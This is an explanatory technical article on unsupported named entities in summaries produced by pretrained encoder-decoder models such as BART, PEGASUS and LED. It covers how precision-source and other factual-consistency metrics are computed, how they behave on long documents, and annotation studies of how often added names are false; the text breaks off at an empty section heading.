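# Entity hallucination in long-document summarisation by pretrained encoder-decoder models

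## How does a summarisation model work, and what is an unsupported entity?

Automatic summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones and so can include things that the document does not contain. One such error is including the name of a country, person, company or gene that appears nowhere in the document.

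Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) give an example of an unsupported entity in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They trained BART, a language model that Facebook AI published in 2019, on BBC news articles and their summaries. One of the test articles was about a coffee study with participants in Italy and the Netherlands. BART's summary states that people in those countries are likely to drink fewer cups "than those in the UK", but the UK does not appear in the article. The sentence is fluent and plausible, so a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which of the three countries is missing from the article.

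A named entity is an expression that refers to a particular thing by name. Nan and colleagues count people, buildings, countries and cities, other places, organisations, nationalities and religious or political groups, and named events. They leave out dates and numbers, which can be written in too many ways to match reliably. Scientific documents need more categories, so Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, retrained their extraction software on biomedical text to pick out genes and diseases.

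An unsupported entity is a named entity in a summary that the source document neither contains nor implies. Nan and colleagues call this error entity hallucination. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) reproduces a BBC article about an aircraft accident on a beach south-west of Lisbon, with a summary that places the beach in Portugal. Anyone who knows where Lisbon is can infer the country, so Portugal would count as supported even if the article never named it. If an article about a study of Italian and Dutch coffee drinkers doesn't mention Britain, however, Britain would be unsupported in its summary, because the study implies nothing about that country.

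"Hallucination" is the wider term for any part of a summary that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that nobody could infer from it. The paper's main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model described his rival Sadiq Khan, whom the article mentions, as a former mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Other models wrote of "Nigel Goldsmith" and "Zac Goldwin", which are extrinsic hallucinations, like the UK in the coffee summary. Every unsupported entity is extrinsic by definition.

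Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define the two types differently. They call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The two definitions mostly agree, but not always. In the survey's own example of an intrinsic error, the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. This error looks extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition, since the year 2021 came from outside the source. The Maynez definition is easier to apply to names, because it depends on whether the source supplies the name and requires no judgement about contradiction.

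A summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. A summary can be factual without being faithful. The Goldsmith article does not give the year of the election, but one model added "2016", as the journalist's own summary had done. The year was right, so the addition was factual but unfaithful. Likewise, if Britons do drink more coffee than Italians, the coffee summary is factual but still unfaithful. Researchers disagree about whether such additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they are correct and improve the summary, whereas Ji and colleagues describe the field's tolerance for hallucination in summarisation as very low.

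### From document to summary

BART and Google's T5 and PEGASUS are encoder-decoder models, in which one network (the encoder) reads the source and another (the decoder) writes the summary. All three use the transformer, a network design whose central operation is attention.

Software first splits the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, so a rare surname usually takes several. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the baseline version of T5. In each layer, self-attention replaces every vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, and a small network then transforms the result. After the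 last layer, the vector for "Netherlands" carries information about both the word and the sentences around it.

The decoder has a similar stack with one extra component. Its self-attention covers only the tokens already written. After that comes cross-attention, the step at which the source enters. The decoder scores its current state against the encoder's vector for each source token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the source vectors. If hᵢ is the vector for source token i and αᵢ its weight, the decoder receives

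c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

and the weights change with every token it writes. A final layer turns the outcome into a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the summary so far. The model adds the chosen token to the summary and repeats this until it produces an end-of-text marker. The probability of the whole summary is the product of the token probabilities at all positions.

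In the formula, each token's probability depends on both the source and the summary so far, and either can make a token likely. After the words "fewer cups of coffee than those in the", a place name is a natural continuation whatever the article says. Cross-attention should make places in the article more likely, but nothing in the formula restricts the choice to them. Some earlier networks had a partial safeguard. *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents* (Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) uses a switch that divides the probability at each step between copying a word from the source and generating one from the vocabulary. T5, BART and PEGASUS use the ordinary transformer design, which has no such switch. Even with a switch, a model can produce unsupported names. The pointer-generator network of *Get To The Point* (2017) had one and still produced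 "Nigel Goldsmith". "Zac Goldwin" looks like an error caused by generating names in pieces, with the surname starting as Goldsmith and ending as something else.

A decoding method uses these probabilities to produce a summary. Greedy decoding, which Raffel and colleagues used for their baseline, takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial summaries, extends each with likely next tokens, and discards all but the most probable results. Once the candidates are complete, it returns the one with the highest overall probability, often after a correction for length. Nan and colleagues kept six candidates for the BBC articles. Keeping more candidates widens the search for probable text, but probable text can still contain an invented name.

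### What the models learn before they see a summary

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model works through a huge body of ordinary text on a task that needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the answers. BART's pretraining text came to 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages. In fine-tuning, the model receives documents paired with reference summaries, the human-written summaries that serve as targets. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

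−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the y's are now the tokens of the reference summary. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the next reference token.

Pretraining greatly reduces the number of summaries that fine-tuning requires. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) beat the previous best scores on six of twelve summarisation datasets after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples from each. The pretraining tasks all involve missing text.

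T5 is pretrained to fill in gaps in text. Raffel and colleagues illustrate the task with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Their procedure removes "for inviting" and "last", and puts a distinct marker in each gap. The correct output is only the missing words, with the markers to show which gap they belong to. In general, the procedure removes 15 per cent of the tokens at random. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a version of T5 with no other pretraining has never received intact text as input or produced natural prose as output. Such a model therefore needs further training before it can summarise.

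BART is pretrained to restore damaged documents. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) masked 30 per cent of the tokens in each document and shuffled its sentences. One mask may replace several tokens or none, so the model must also work out how many are missing. Unlike T5, it writes out the entire original, including the undamaged parts. Lewis and colleagues observe that if the damage destroyed all information about the source, BART would be equivalent to a language model, which continues text from its own earlier words with no document to consult.

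PEGASUS is pretrained to regenerate whole sentences. Zhang and colleagues wanted a task as close to summarisation as possible, so their procedure selects the sentences that share the most words with the rest of the document, removes them, and uses them as the target. Because of this overlap, the remaining text often gives good clues to the missing content, but it may not include the names. If a person appears only in a removed sentence, the model cannot find that person's name in the remaining text. For the large model, the procedure selected 45 per cent of sentences but left a fifth of those in place to encourage copying.

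All three tasks, then, reward a model for supplying text that its input lacks. A comparison by Lewis and colleagues suggests that this is a large part of why the tasks are useful. They pretrained small versions of BART on text damaged in different ways, fine-tuned them, and measured their perplexity on human summaries of BBC articles, where lower perplexity means better prediction. The version trained to fill masked gaps scored 6.61, compared with 10.93 for one that only put shuffled sentences back in order, with no words missing, and 17.14 for one that only found the true start of a rotated document. However, because perplexity measures agreement with the human summary, a model can improve its score by predicting names that appear in the summary but not in the article.

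This alone does not show that pretraining causes unsupported names. Most of what BART writes during pretraining is copied from its input, which is why Lewis and colleagues regard the task as close to summarisation. Maynez and colleagues also found that human judges rated a pretrained model's summaries of BBC articles as more faithful than those of models without pretraining.

BART and PEGASUS have a practical limit of about 1,000 input tokens. Longer documents are usually truncated, so the model never receives the text past the limit. *Longformer* (2020) introduced LED, which starts from BART's weights and accepts about 16,000 tokens. *Big Bird* (2020) introduced BigBird-PEGASUS, which starts from PEGASUS's weights and uses sparse attention in its encoder. Each token attends to only some of the others, so longer inputs fit in memory. Much larger models have since overtaken this family in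 general ability, but it remains a standard point of comparison. For example, *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) compared its method with BART, T5 and LED.

### Short and long datasets

Research on these models often uses the same five datasets. The average lengths below come from *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022), which measured all five in the same way.

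| Dataset | Source document | Source length (tokens) | Reference summary | Summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news article | 438 | The article's introductory sentence | 24 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News article | 774 | The publisher's bullet points | 55 |
| PubMed | Biomedical research paper | 3,143 | The paper's abstract | 208 |
| arXiv | Research paper, mostly physics, mathematics or computing | 6,446 | The paper's abstract | 242 |
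| GovReport | Report from a US congressional research or audit office | 9,409 | The report's own summary | 607 |

The tokens in this table are roughly words, since Huang and colleagues, who built GovReport, give the same average document length of 9,409 in words. The models' own tokens are often smaller, so a document takes up more of the input limit than the table suggests. Even by the table's count, a limit of 1,024 tokens fits an average XSum article but covers only about a sixth of an average arXiv paper and a ninth of an average GovReport document.

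The coffee article and much of the evidence about unsupported names come from XSum, an unusual dataset. Its builders removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the summary of the rest. Narayan and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the words in these summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17 per cent for CNN and DailyMail. Summaries in the long-document datasets stay much closer to their sources. Koh and colleagues calculated that words or phrases matching the source make up 68 per cent of the summary in XSum, 92 per cent in arXiv and 94 per cent in GovReport. The target summaries used to fine-tune a model on research papers therefore contain far fewer new words, so an error rate from XSum is a poor guide to that model's behaviour.

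### Why the usual score can miss a wrong name

Nearly all papers on summarisation report ROUGE, a score for word overlap between a generated summary and the reference summary. There are three common versions, which *GoSum* (2022) defines briefly: ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Each combines precision (the matched share of the generated summary) with recall (the matched share of the reference). For ROUGE-1, with m matching words, a generated summary of g words and a reference of r words, the score is

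2m / (g + r)

and authors usually multiply it by 100.

The coffee example shows that ROUGE cannot distinguish a supported name from an unsupported one, because it does not use the source article. The reference summary, "Researchers have identified a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption", has 11 words, and BART's summary has 23. They share three words ("a", "to" and "coffee"), which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 17.6. Replacing "UK" in BART's summary with "France", or with "Italy", which the article does mention, leaves the score unchanged because the reference names no country.

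When the reference contains the right name, a wrong name in the generated summary lowers ROUGE-1, but the effect shrinks as summaries get longer. If the generated summary and the reference have the same length, one wrong word lowers the score by about 4 points in a 24-word XSum summary and by less than 0.2 in a 607-word GovReport summary. The second difference is too small to distinguish from the effect of ordinary variations in wording. *Longformer* reports identical ROUGE-1 scores of 46.63 for LED and BigBird-PEGASUS on arXiv papers, but the two models could still have invented quite different numbers of names.

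The reference summary can also be flawed. In the Goldsmith case, the journalist's summary contained "2016", so a model was credited for adding a year that was not in the article. References for long documents often have more basic flaws, such as missing content. Koh and colleagues inspected 743 reference summaries from arXiv and found flaws of this kind in more than 60 per cent of them. In over 15 per cent, at least half of the summary was affected.

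ROUGE gives some indication of a summary's quality. Among the summaries of the Goldsmith article that Maynez and colleagues print, the one with the highest ROUGE-1 score, 66.7, correctly describes Zac Goldsmith as contesting the election. But the "Zac Goldwin" summary scored 42.4, higher than the 35.3 for the one about Sadiq Khan, in which every name was real. Across their whole sample, ROUGE correlated less well with human judgements of faithfulness than software that tests whether the source entails the summary. Nan and colleagues checked names directly against the source, using a measure called precision-source, which is the share of named entities in a summary that have a match in the source document.

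## How are unsupported entities counted?

Nan and colleagues calculate precision-source in three steps:

1. They run named-entity recognition, which finds and classifies names, on the generated summary. They use spaCy, a general-purpose language-processing library. The number of entities found is N(h), where h stands for "hypothesis", another word for the generated summary.
2. They search the source document for each entity. Any n-gram of the name, meaning any run of one or more consecutive words in it, is enough for a match. "Obama" in the source matches "Barack Obama" in the summary, and "Harvard" matches "Harvard University". Capital letters make no difference, and a lone stop word such as "the" does not count.
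3. They divide the number of matched entities, N(h∩s), by the total:

precision-source = N(h∩s) / N(h)

In BART's coffee summary, two of the three countries have a match, so its precision-source is 2/3, or 67 per cent.

A summary can score 100 per cent by naming one supported person and leaving out everyone who matters. Nan and colleagues therefore add three scores that compare the generated summary with the reference summary. If N(t) is the number of entities in the reference and N(h∩t) is the number of generated entities with a match there, then

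precision-target = N(h∩t) / N(h)

recall-target = N(h∩t) / N(t)

and F1-target combines the two:

F1-target = 2 × precision-target × recall-target / (precision-target + recall-target)

### A worked example

Suppose an audit report says that the Northfield Transit Authority, headed by Maria Quint, has hired Delmar Engineering to rebuild a bridge at Port Ansley, and that the Kessler Foundation is paying. A model summarises the report as: "Maria Quint of the Northfield Transit Authority said Delmar Engineering would rebuild the bridge at Port Ansley with money from Canada." The reference summary is: "The Northfield Transit Authority has hired Delmar Engineering to rebuild the Port Ansley bridge, and the Kessler Foundation will pay."

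| Entity in the generated summary | In the source? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Quint | Yes | No |
| Northfield Transit Authority | Yes | Yes |
| Delmar Engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Port Ansley | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | No |

Four of the five entities are in the source, so precision-source is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Three are in the reference, so precision-target is 3/5, or 60 per cent. The reference has four entities, so recall-target is 3/4, or 75 per cent. F1-target is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67 per cent.

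The name Maria Quint lowers precision-target even though the report supports it. Conversely, if the reference had mentioned Canada, the target scores would have counted that unsupported name as correct. To prevent this, Nan and colleagues tested their models only on references whose names all had a match in the source, which left 7,574 of the 11,299 test articles in XSum. The excluded third may well include the articles for which a model is most likely to add a name, in which case the published scores are somewhat too favourable.

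The result also depends on how scores are averaged over many summaries. If one summary has five entities, four of them supported, and another has a single unsupported entity, the mean of the two summaries' scores is 40 per cent (the macro average), but pooling all six entities gives 67 per cent (the micro average). Nan and colleagues report both, and for BART on XSum they differ by less than a percentage point.

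The second choice is whether to count every mention of a name or each name only once. If the bridge summary mentioned Port Ansley three more times, seven of eight mentions would match and precision-source would rise to 88 per cent, even though Canada would still be unmatched. Counting each name once would keep it at 80 per cent. In *Hallucination Reduction in Long Input Text Summarization*, Rehman, Mandal and colleagues (2023) calculated both versions for LED on PubMed papers and got 93.4 per cent for unique names and 94.8 per cent for all mentions.

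### What matching gets wrong

Nan and colleagues checked their method by hand on ten XSum reference summaries and found no mistakes. In a larger check, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) used 2,838 entities, including dates and numbers, from BART's summaries of 800 XSum articles. People labelled each entity as supported or not. On a test portion of the data, a simple word-overlap check agreed with the human labels 92.9 per cent of the time. Labelling every entity as supported would have agreed about 69 per cent of the time, so word overlap clearly helps to identify unsupported entities in short news.

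Under Nan and colleagues' rule, an entity counts as supported if any n-gram in it appears in the source, so one shared word is usually enough. Changing "Maria Quint" to "Maria Lopez" in the bridge summary would leave precision-source at 80 per cent, because "Maria" is in the report. "Nigel Goldsmith", from the article about the London mayoral candidate, would count as supported for the same reason. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a summary that attributes a study to Johns Hopkins University when the source says Mayo Clinic. The wrong institution would count as supported if the word "university" occurred anywhere in the source. Requiring the whole name to match would prevent this, but it would also reject "Barack Obama" whenever the source has only "Obama".

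Aliases and abbreviations cause the opposite error. If the bridge summary had used "NTA" and the report always spelled out the authority's name, precision-source would fall to 60 per cent even though the summary would be just as faithful. Such aliases are common in medical writing. Katwe and colleagues give the example of "myocardial infarction", "MI" and "heart attack", which all name one condition but are treated by spaCy as three entities.

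One proposed entity index, which compares names in the source, the reference and the generated summary, gave a bad medical summary that invented conditions a higher score (0.298) than a good one that used synonyms (0.272). Mapping each term to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary, before the comparison corrected the order, with 0.470 for the good summary and 0.345 for the bad one. Across 50 PubMed articles, however, the mapping raised the index by only 0.007 on average, and by at most 0.11. Synonyms can therefore reverse the ranking of two summaries without much effect on a model's average score.

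*SPEER* (2024), a study of summaries of long clinical records, defines the hallucination rate as the share of entity mentions in the generated summary that have no synonym in the source notes. One minus this rate is a version of precision-source that counts synonyms as matches.

If the entity recogniser misses an invented gene name, the name is left out of the calculation. Katwe and colleagues list gene names, chemical formulas and legal citations among the things that general-purpose recognisers may misread. Rehman and colleagues used scispaCy, a version of spaCy specialised for scientific text, but found on inspection that many of the phrases it marked as entities were unimportant. They had also removed numerals from the documents, which would make the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 identical.

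Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature*, also fine-tuned LED on PubMed papers with an input limit of 8,192 tokens, but they obtained a precision-source of 59.4 per cent, about 35 points below Rehman and colleagues' figures. The choice of recogniser may explain part of the gap. Alambo and colleagues used one from the same scispaCy family, but it was trained on a corpus about chemicals and diseases, whose technical names are less likely to match by chance than an ordinary phrase such as "control group". The test documents also differed. Rehman and colleagues used 236 papers whose abstracts had passed a filter for unmatched names, while Alambo and colleagues averaged their results over PubMed papers and a second collection, which they had assembled from sentences in many abstracts. The gap is therefore weak evidence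 about LED. Precision-source is useful for comparing models within one study, but not across studies.

Precision-source does not penalise a summary for misrepresenting a supported entity. "Delmar Engineering said Maria Quint would rebuild the bridge" scores 100 per cent because it contains only supported entities, even though the names are in the wrong places. Calling Sadiq Khan a former mayor would not lower a summary's score either. Nan and colleagues excluded such errors because the tools for extracting relations were not yet accurate enough. In Cao and colleagues' data, 55 of the 2,838 entities, or about 2 per cent, misrepresented something in the article. Cao and colleagues removed these before testing the word-overlap check, so its 92.9 per cent accuracy excludes errors it was bound to miss.

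### Why a longer source raises the score

A long document contains more words, and so offers an invented name more chances to match by accident. Take the word "university" in the Johns Hopkins example, and suppose that it occurs on average once in every 5,000 words of text. If words were scattered at random, the chance of finding it at least once in a document of n words would be

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

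This is about 8 per cent for an average XSum article of 438 words and about 85 per cent for an average GovReport document of 9,409 words.

Suppose that one in five entities is unsupported in the summaries of each of two models, and that each invented name contains one word of this frequency. The model that summarises news would have an expected precision-source of about 82 per cent, and the one that summarises government reports about 97 per cent. Accidental matches account for the entire difference, so the second model's higher score does not mean that it is more faithful.

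Adding text to a source can create matches with names in the summary but never removes one. The number of chance matches depends on the names, since real words cluster by topic and many invented names contain no common word. "Goldwin", for example, is unlikely to appear by chance even in a very long report. Some of the new matches are legitimate. A long report is more likely than a short article to contain both an organisation's full name and its abbreviation, so fewer aliases go unmatched. A longer source also contains more real names for a model to put in the wrong place, and matching misses all of those errors.

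BART's precision-source on XSum was 93.6 per cent when Nan and colleagues pooled all entities, close to the 94.8 per cent that Rehman and colleagues found for LED on PubMed. The two studies used different entity recognisers. Even with the same recogniser, these figures would not show that the two models add names at similar rates, because the average PubMed paper is about seven times as long as the average XSum article.

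Truncation creates a further problem, because "the source" can mean either the whole document or the part the model received. Suppose a model with a limit of 1,024 tokens summarises a GovReport document and names five agencies. Two are in the part it received, two appear only later in the report, and one appears nowhere. Precision-source is 80 per cent when measured against the full document but 40 per cent against the truncated text.

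Both figures are useful. The first measures how many of the names appear in the report, and the second measures how many the model could have taken from its input. The two agencies from the unread pages are supported entities, but the model must have guessed them or drawn them from its training. A study of why models add names needs the second figure, because the first counts lucky guesses as supported. But scoring a model only against its truncated input would make it look less faithful to the full document than it is.

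### Which metrics agree with human judgement on long documents?

Because matching ignores relations between names, researchers have developed metrics that assess whole statements. Most tests of these metrics used short texts. Zhong and Litman (2025) note in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* that the standard benchmarks contain documents of under 1,000 words with summaries of a few sentences.

In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) tested fourteen metrics on long documents. They generated summaries of arXiv papers and GovReport documents with twelve versions of BART and PEGASUS, and sampled 204 summaries from each dataset. Three people checked each of the 4,190 sentences against the source. A summary's human score is the percentage of its sentences judged consistent with the source, averaged over the three people. On average, 84 per cent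 of annotators agreed with the majority verdict, so the human scores contain some noise.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between several metrics and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Metric | What it measures | arXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap with the reference | −0.08 | −0.12 |
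| BARTScore, fine-tuned | Probability of the summary given the source | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | Whether source sentences entail summary sentences | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| FactCC | Verdict of a classifier trained on corrupted sentences | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| OpenIE | Agreement between subject–relation–object triples | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| QUAL | Agreement between answers to questions | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FEQA | Agreement between answers to questions | 0.06 | −0.08 |

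ROUGE-1 had no reliable relationship with factual consistency, although it was the best of the fourteen metrics at predicting relevance, or how many of the reference's main ideas a summary contains. Fine-tuned BARTScore did best overall. It uses a BART model trained to summarise the same kind of document, and averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the summary's tokens. A low score means the model was unlikely to generate that summary from the source. The correlation of 0.51 on GovReport is the highest in the table, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in human scores. It also depends on suitable training data, and fell to 0.19 when Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BARTScore on arXiv papers and applied it to GovReport.

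FactCC was trained on real source sentences and artificially damaged ones. SummaC needs no such training. It splits the text into sentences and tests for entailment, that is, whether one sentence must be true if another is. The question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. Neither QUAL nor FEQA had a Pearson correlation significantly different from zero on either dataset.

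The comparison is not quite fair because the metrics did not all use the same source text. Koh and colleagues extended BARTScore and FactCC to about 8,000 tokens, but QUAL and FEQA accept only 512, so Koh and colleagues gave them an extract instead of the full document. If a summary names an agency that appears in the document but not in the extract, a question about the agency has no correct answer in the extract. The weak results for these two metrics may therefore be due as much to the missing text as to the method. Subject matter also affected the results. Replacing FEQA's language model with one trained on scientific text raised its correlation on arXiv from 0.06 to 0.22.

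Koh and colleagues left out one type of error at a time and recalculated the correlations to see which errors each metric detects. The two types that matter most for names are entity errors, in which the wrong person, thing or attribute fills a role in the sentence, and out-of-article errors, which add content that the source lacks. An unsupported name could be an entity error if it replaces the right name, or an out-of-article error if it comes with a new claim.

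SummaC responded strongly to both types. BARTScore and OpenIE were poor at detecting entity errors, despite BARTScore's high overall correlation. Koh and colleagues suggest that BARTScore rates a closely related entity as plausible. This is a serious weakness for counting unsupported entities, because a name that a summarisation model is likely to invent may also receive a high probability when a similar model scores the summary. BARTScore and OpenIE were better at detecting incorrectly linked sentences. Since BARTScore and SummaC have different strengths, Koh and colleagues averaged the two, which raised the correlation to 0.38 on arXiv and 0.59 on GovReport.

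Koh and colleagues took summaries from all twelve models for each document, so the 204 summaries per dataset cover only 17 documents. Other long-document results partly differ from theirs. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) reports that FactCC correlated poorly with human judgements of PubMed summaries, and that ROUGE-2 was among the best of the existing metrics, though none correlated strongly.

Koh and colleagues did not include precision-source. The closest evidence comes from short news, where Katwe and colleagues compared their entity index with human ratings of 16 summarisation systems. The index had a correlation of 0.15 with consistency ratings, about the same as ROUGE-1's 0.16. This may understate the value of counting names, because about 82 per cent of the summaries had the top consistency rating, which left few differences to predict, and because the index also depends on which names the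 reference contains. Even so, the case for precision-source on long documents rests on its simple definition, not on demonstrated agreement with readers.

### Do scores change when the meaning stays the same?

A good metric should give similar scores to two summaries that make the same claims in different words. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested whether metrics do this, using human-written summaries from three datasets: 260 of science-fiction stories, 351 of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 that each draw on several computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, depending on the dataset.

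The researchers used GPT-4o to edit each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its accuracy: paraphrasing the text, simplifying sentences, substituting synonyms, reducing the variety of words, introducing equivalent negations, shortening the summary, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. They then scored the original and edited versions with six metrics.

Most of these metrics cannot process a long document at once, so Mujahid and colleagues adopted a retrieval method from *LongDocFACTScore*. For each summary sentence, the method finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds their neighbours to form short passages. The metric scores the summary sentence against each passage, and the highest score is kept. The summary's score is the average over all its sentences.

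The table shows average scores for the legal summaries, where the metrics were least stable. SummaC appears in two versions, which combine sentence scores differently. AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are newer models trained to judge whether one text supports another, and UniEval also rates qualities such as fluency.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
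|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed under paraphrasing, synonym substitution and shortening. BARTScore was the best metric in Koh and colleagues' comparison, but the version tested here, which was fine-tuned on news, lost more than half its value under synonym substitution alone. AlignScore fell by 0.14 under paraphrasing.

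The largest drops came with negation, but they are weak evidence against the metrics because many of the edits seem to have changed the meaning. In an automatic check, between 54 and 68 per cent of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5 per cent for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. Their printed example does not support this. The original summary says that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited one says that they do not, so a low score for that sentence is correct.

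The retrieval settings also affected the scores. When the passages grew from one sentence to five, AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while SummaC-ZS's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues regard the increases as improvements because the summaries were written by experts or otherwise trusted. Without human labels, though, a higher score could also mean that a metric has become more lenient. In the legal and fiction datasets, most metrics gave lower scores to general claims that resembled many parts of the source, perhaps because the evidence was too scattered to fit in one passage.

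None of the seven edits put a wrong name into a summary, so the experiment measures false alarms, not missed errors. Its figures do suggest that a single wrong name could barely change an average score. The science-fiction summaries average 12.5 sentences, and their mean AlignScore was 0.18. If an invented name reduced one typical sentence's score to zero, the summary's score would fall by only about 0.014. Shortening the summaries lowered the mean score by 0.07, about five times as much.

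Scoring a summary by its lowest sentence score instead of the average would keep one bad sentence from being averaged out, but one false alarm could then determine the whole score. Zhong and Litman propose a compromise that gives more weight to sentences whose structure makes errors more likely. In their data from arXiv and GovReport, 79 per cent of sentences with entity errors had several linked clauses or phrases, compared with 69 per cent of sentences without errors. Adjusting the scores for structure improved detection on several long-document benchmarks.

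## How common are unsupported entities, and are they always false?

Two studies checked by hand whether the material that models added to summaries of BBC articles was true. Maynez and colleagues found that nearly all of it was false. Cao and colleagues, who studied a newer model, found that about half of the entities it added were factually correct.

### Errors in whole summaries

Maynez and colleagues randomly sampled 500 articles from the XSum test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models. Three of the models had no pretraining: the pointer-generator network, a convolutional network and a transformer called TranS2S. The fourth, BertS2S, was also a transformer. Its encoder and decoder started from the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model, and its cross-attention started from random values.

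Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and labelled any unsupported words as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators said so.

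The table gives each result as a percentage of the 500 summaries from each writer.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

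Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Dividing the last column by the extrinsic column gives 94 per cent for the four models together and just under 90 per cent for BertS2S. The journalists added material at least as often as the models did, but Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

The rates depend heavily on the counting rule. Under the rule above, about 23 per cent of the 2,500 summaries were faithful. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) reused the same annotations in *TRUE* but took a majority vote on whether each summary contained any hallucination, and only 10.2 per cent counted as faithful. This is probably partly because annotators can agree that a summary has an error without marking the same word.

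None of these figures measures how often entities are unsupported. The marked passages in BertS2S's summaries averaged about six words, and many contained a whole claim.

### Errors in single entities

Cao and colleagues recorded whether each of the 2,838 entities in their BART summaries was correct, as well as whether the article supported it. Annotators first checked whether the article implied the entity in the context where the summary used it. If it did not, they searched Wikipedia and Google for evidence that the entity was correct. If they found no evidence for or against it, they labelled it non-factual.

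Each part of a description was judged separately. One article about asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The surname is supported, while the first name and title are unsupported but true. In another summary, BART places a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe". The article does not name the cafe, and the siege took place at the Lindt Cafe, so the name is both unsupported and false.

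| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported, true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About 30 per cent of the entities were unsupported, and 51 per cent of those were true. These totals include dates and numbers, which BART often got wrong. Dates made up 32 per cent of the unsupported entities that were false or unverifiable, but 9 per cent of those that were true. The published percentages imply that about two thirds of the unsupported names of people, places and organisations were true, compared with about a quarter of the unsupported dates.

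### Why the two results differ

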